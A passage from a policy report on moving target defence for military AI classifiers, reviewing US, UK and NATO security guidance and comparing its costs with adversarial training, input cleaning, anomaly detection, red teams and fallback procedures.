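Of the public US, UK and NATO rules and guidance, NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (SP 800-160 Volume 2) comes closest to recommending moving target defence. It is a handbook for building systems that keep working under attack, and its 14 techniques include diversity and unpredictability. NIST tells developers to prepare resources such as "diverse implementations of critical system elements", and to apply adversarial testing to the different instances or versions of a system. But NIST warns that no technique suits every system, and leaves organisations free to use some or all of its advice. The handbook covers computer systems in general and does not set a standard for how different two learned models should be.

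The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 is binding but less specific. Under US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the Pentagon had until mid-June 2026 to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems, with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The section lists threats such as model tampering, model extraction, prompt injection and jailbreaks. It doesn't mention adversarial examples against classifiers, though the list is open-ended. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, covering adversarial tampering, data poisoning and theft. Under the same section, the Pentagon must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow development. Neither section calls for diversity or unpredictability, and the second could make an expensive defence with uncertain benefits harder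 to justify.

More detail may come from Section 1533 of the same act, which requires a framework for assessing AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements, by June 2027 (WilmerHale, *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity*, 2025). The Pentagon was also due to give Congress a review of its AI security by 31 August 2026 (Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, August 2026). Neither the review nor the new policy appears to be public. For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could help investigators compare failures across versions of a model.

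The Pentagon's AI security guide includes a control called "Predictable Behavior", which comes under input validation and concerns how a system handles invalid inputs. This control does not ban random models, but the guide's tables contain no control for using varied or randomly chosen models.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires security analyses to consider adversarial examples, which are misleading inputs that make an AI system give a wrong output. It also says that a secure system may need to defend and monitor itself with minimal manual interference, which would be compatible with a moving model. But it lists unpredictable and adaptive behaviour among the problems that make AI hard to assure, and forbids the use of AI where those problems present too much risk. The policy's sections on testing, security and assurance do not require models to differ or to change unpredictably. Britain's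 National Cyber Security Centre has published a framework that offers a common language for describing attacks on machine learning and analysing threats, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

Public NATO guidance is less developed. According to the British policy, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was working on a certification standard for responsible AI in November 2024. In the meantime, allies would find a moving model harder to share, because British officials must satisfy themselves that any foreign AI they use meets British policy, even if its owner keeps changing it.

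### What else the same budget could buy

A moving defence competes for money, computing power and staff with measures that are easier to test.

| Measure | Helps most against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Moving models | Attackers with an old or stolen copy | Repeated building, testing and delivery |
| Adversarial training | Small perturbations, even from white-box attackers | Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs |
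| Input cleaning | Attacks designed for the bare classifier | Little evidence against adaptive attacks |
| Several types of sensor | Patterns that affect one physical property | Weight, power and price |
| Anomaly detection | Repeated queries and unusual inputs | False alarms |
| Red teams | Weaknesses the developer has overlooked | They find problems but don't fix them |
| Fallback procedures | Any failure, whether an attack or a fault | An opponent may trigger them on purpose |

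Ten-step adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training and produces one model, which the force can test once and install everywhere. The moving set in *MorphStrata* took about 36 times as much as ordinary training when its copies trained on BIM examples. With that much computation, a developer could adversarially train one model each for a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar, and have some left over for testing. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tasks. Unlike the three sensor models, the moving set would also need much of that computation again at each renewal.

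Adversarial training doesn't always help, however. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares nine defended versions of a malware detector. One of the defences reduced the share of malware detected by 32–44%, a severe loss for a system that mostly handles unmodified malware. Ryan and colleagues add that adversarial training can backfire when data is scarce, as it often is for rare military targets.

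Input cleaning happens before the classifier, so a force can add it without retraining the classifier. *MAPE* (2026) describes a cleaner that uses several pre-trained models. It needs more training than methods without a deep network, but a similar amount of computation to run as comparable cleaners. Because the software reuses memory, the cleaner's memory use depends on the size of the largest model rather than the total size of all the models. A moving defence that runs its models one after another could save working memory in the same way, provided it has time to load each one. As with the radio denoiser, the main doubt is whether cleaning still works against an attacker who knows about it.

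Anomaly detection and red teams make the other measures more effective. A detector can help the force decide when to change models, which avoids needless renewals, but someone has to deal with its false alarms. At one false alarm per 25 clean inputs, the rate in one of fMTD's road-sign tests, a camera that takes ten frames a second would raise 24 a minute. Red teams are inexpensive by military standards, since DARPA's three public SABER contracts add up to about $12.6 million. The red teams' findings would show whether opponents can get close enough to a model for changing it to be useful.

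Fallback procedures probably give the most protection for the effort, because they don't depend on what caused the failure. Under the British policy, developers should consider whether to make a system "fail safe" or "fail operational" under attack. If a drone's camera data seems unreliable, the drone might return to base, which is safe, or carry on with radar alone, which keeps the mission going. An opponent who learns what triggers the safe response can use it to send drones home, so the operator needs to test the fallback as carefully as the model.

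A moving model costs least to field where a force has to retrain its models anyway. Malware changes, radio environments differ and armies repaint their vehicles, so a fixed model gradually becomes less accurate. A force that already tests and distributes an updated model every month could train several versions and give them to different groups of units. It would pay for the extra training and testing, but could use its existing delivery system and approval process.
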